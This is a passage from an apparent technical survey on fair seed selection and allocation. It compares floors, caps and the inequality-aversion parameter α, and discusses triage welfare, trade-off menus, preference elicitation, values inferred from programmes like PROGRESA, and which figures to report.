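The algorithm based on Saturate also works when the planner caps the loss in the total. It tests whether some seed set can reach both a given total and a given minimum, so the planner can fix the required total and search for the highest minimum. The cap depends on an estimate of the best total, and an estimate that is too low permits a larger loss than the planner intended.

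The worst-off may get nothing under a cap. With one seed in the Xavier network, a 50% cap keeps the popular person as the seed and leaves Xavier at zero.

### When circumstances change

A floor of 10%, a cap of 25% and α = 0 all put eight of the 12 seeds in A and four in B. They stop agreeing as soon as the facts change. Suppose half the peer leaders in B drop out, so that a seed there informs half a person on average. The best total is still 48, but each rule now gives a different plan:

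| Rule | A's rate | B's rate | People informed | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10% | 20% | 10% | 20 | 58% |
| α = 0 | 40% | 5% | 34 | 29% |
| Cap of 25% | 43% | 4% | 36 | 25% |

With a floor, A bears the whole loss from the change, and with a cap, B does. A floor therefore suits a benefit that people shouldn't go without, such as a landslide warning, as long as someone checks the size of the loss each time. A cap suits a programme that has promised its funders a certain total. A planner who sets α instead fixes how much one person counts relative to another and lets both rates change.

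Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, let the priority for the worst-off itself depend on how well people are doing. Their model is medical triage, where hospitals normally treat the sickest first but in a disaster turn to those most likely to survive. In the simplest version, the welfare v of a plan solves

$$v=(1-v)\,\bar u+v\,u_{\min}$$

where ū is the average chance of survival and u_min the lowest. The higher the welfare, the more the minimum counts.

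Suppose 100 patients need a ventilator and only 50 ventilators are available. Without one, vulnerable patients have a 10% chance of survival and stronger patients 40%, and a ventilator doubles either chance. If ten patients are vulnerable, treating them first gives 54 expected survivors, compared with 57 if stronger patients go first, but v is higher (0.40 against 0.39). If 50 are vulnerable, treating them first gives 30 expected survivors instead of 45, and v is lower (0.27 against 0.33). Maximin would treat the vulnerable first in both cases.

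Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite rule, in which priority for the worst-off grows as welfare falls. They cite governments that moved education money towards vulnerable students during crises. The mathematics doesn't favour either direction, so policymakers who want a programme's priorities to shift with welfare have to choose one.

### Showing the whole curve

A planner can see what different values of α, a floor or a cap would do before choosing one. *Fair Influence Maximization* recommends solving for a moderate number of α values and letting the user inspect the resulting plans, as it did for Sitka. It predicts that most users will choose the highest α whose gap between groups they can accept. Choosing by the gap is convenient, but α doesn't control the gap directly, so someone who cares mainly about the worst-off group would do better to plot that group's rate instead.

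Varying the weights in a weighted sum of the total and the lowest rate is a poor way to draw the curve. In the 12-seed example the possible plans lie on a straight line, so the weighted sum selects the total-maximising plan if a point for B is worth less than 1.2 people and the maximin plan if it is worth more. None of the seven splits in between is the single best plan at any weighting. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) makes the same point about two quantities that must add up to one, where every division is a reasonable candidate but one of the two extremes always maximises the weighted sum. Raising a floor on the lowest rate in steps finds the plans in between.

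The full curve can contain too many plans to review. Kim and colleagues look for a short menu of plans that is nearly optimal for every degree of inequality aversion. Their scale runs from the total to the minimum and matches α when groups have equal weights. The method finds the best plan near the maximin end, then checks how far toward the total that plan stays within a chosen tolerance of the best score. It solves for a new plan at that point and repeats.

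On data from ARMMAN's health calls, one policy achieved at least 92% of the best score everywhere on the scale, so it kept at least 92% of both the best total and the best minimum, which are the scores at the ends. A menu of two policies achieved 98%. The comparison covers only a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy achieved only 71%, two achieved 90% and four nearly 100%. Policies with similar scores can still favour different people. The three policies in one menu for the health calls had quite different effects across age and education groups, so planners should see each group's outcome as well as the score.

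A planner can also follow *Fair Policy Targeting* and pick the fairest of the plans that can't be improved for one group without harming another. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for learning policies from data, notes that the planner has to estimate this set of plans and choose a measure of unfairness. The choice of measure can determine which plan is picked. In the 12-seed example, minimising the gap in outcome rates puts four seeds in A, while minimising the gap in the share of each group selected puts eight there.

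### Asking people

Most of the people a programme serves would not understand a question about α, but their choices between plans can reveal it. For example, starting from a plan with eight seeds in A and four in B, a planner could ask them whether it is worth informing eight fewer people in A to inform two more in B. Someone who says yes has an α below about −0.3. If they then refuse a second exchange on the same terms, their α is above about −3. These two answers leave a wide range for α, but they rule out both the total objective and leximin.

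The result depends on who answers, since group A has two thirds of the members and could outvote B. It also depends on the wording, since people's choices in veil-of-ignorance experiments changed when researchers replaced descriptions of the principles with neutral labels. If the question uses the real numbers in each group, people can at least see what they would be giving up.

### Inferring values from past decisions

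A programme's earlier choices also imply values. It may put someone first because that person gains more, or because it gives that person's gains more weight. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) separate these two reasons in *What Do Policies Value?* Their 2022 working paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, describes the method. Researchers first use a randomised trial to estimate how much each household would gain. They then find the weights on households and outcomes that best explain how the programme ranked the households.

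An analysis of PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico, estimated the weights implied by its ranking of households. Indigenous households were more likely to qualify, but they also gained so much more from the programme that the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7% less weight than other households. Each additional household member raised the implied weight by 5.7%, and a head of household with a high-school education lowered it by 32.8%.

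The weight fell by 0.14% for each 1% rise in income. A household with half the income of another therefore counted only about 10% more. This corresponds to an α of about 0.86, which is much closer to the total objective than to maximin. But this comparison is between households of the same size and education. Poor households tend to be larger and less educated, so the programme's overall priority for them was stronger.

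The implied weights were similar to those from the researchers' 2021 survey of Mexican residents, which used hypothetical allocations. This agreement is encouraging, but the method assigns no value to any outcome the researchers leave out. It also requires trial data on the kinds of household the programme excluded as well as those it served. If officials favoured a group that the analysis omits, the method can attribute that preference to income or another trait correlated with membership of that group.

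An allocation can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a past programme put eight seeds in A and four in B. Because seeds can't be divided, any α from about −0.1 to 0.1 would produce that split, but so would a proportional quota chosen without considering outcomes. The inferred values of α show which trade-offs are consistent with the allocation, but the people responsible still have to say whether they want those trade-offs.

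### Figures to report

A reader can judge a compromise only by seeing it next to the plans it rejected. For the plan with eight seeds in A and four in B, the main figures would be these:

| Figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Size of each group and the share who knew before | 80 and 40 people; 0% in both |
| Outcome rate of each group under the chosen plan | 40% and 10% |
| The same rates under the total-maximising plan | 60% and 0% |
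| The same rates under the maximin plan | 20% and 20% |
| Share of each group selected as seeds | 10% and 10% |
| People informed, and the best total found | 36 and 48 |
| Price of fairness, as a share of the best total | 25% |
| Cost of one more percentage point for the worst-off group | 1.2 people |
| Nearest alternatives | 39 informed with B at 7.5%; 33 informed with B at 12.5% |
| Rule, its setting and who chose it | For example, a floor of 10%, set by a named board before the seeds were chosen |

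The report should also give margins of error for estimated rates and, for simulated rates, the range of passing probabilities the planner tried. It should name the algorithm too, because a weak one can exaggerate the loss from maximin. On the Antelope Valley network with ten seeds, Rui and colleagues measured that loss as 2% with LP-Greedy and 13% when seeds were chosen greedily to raise the minimum.
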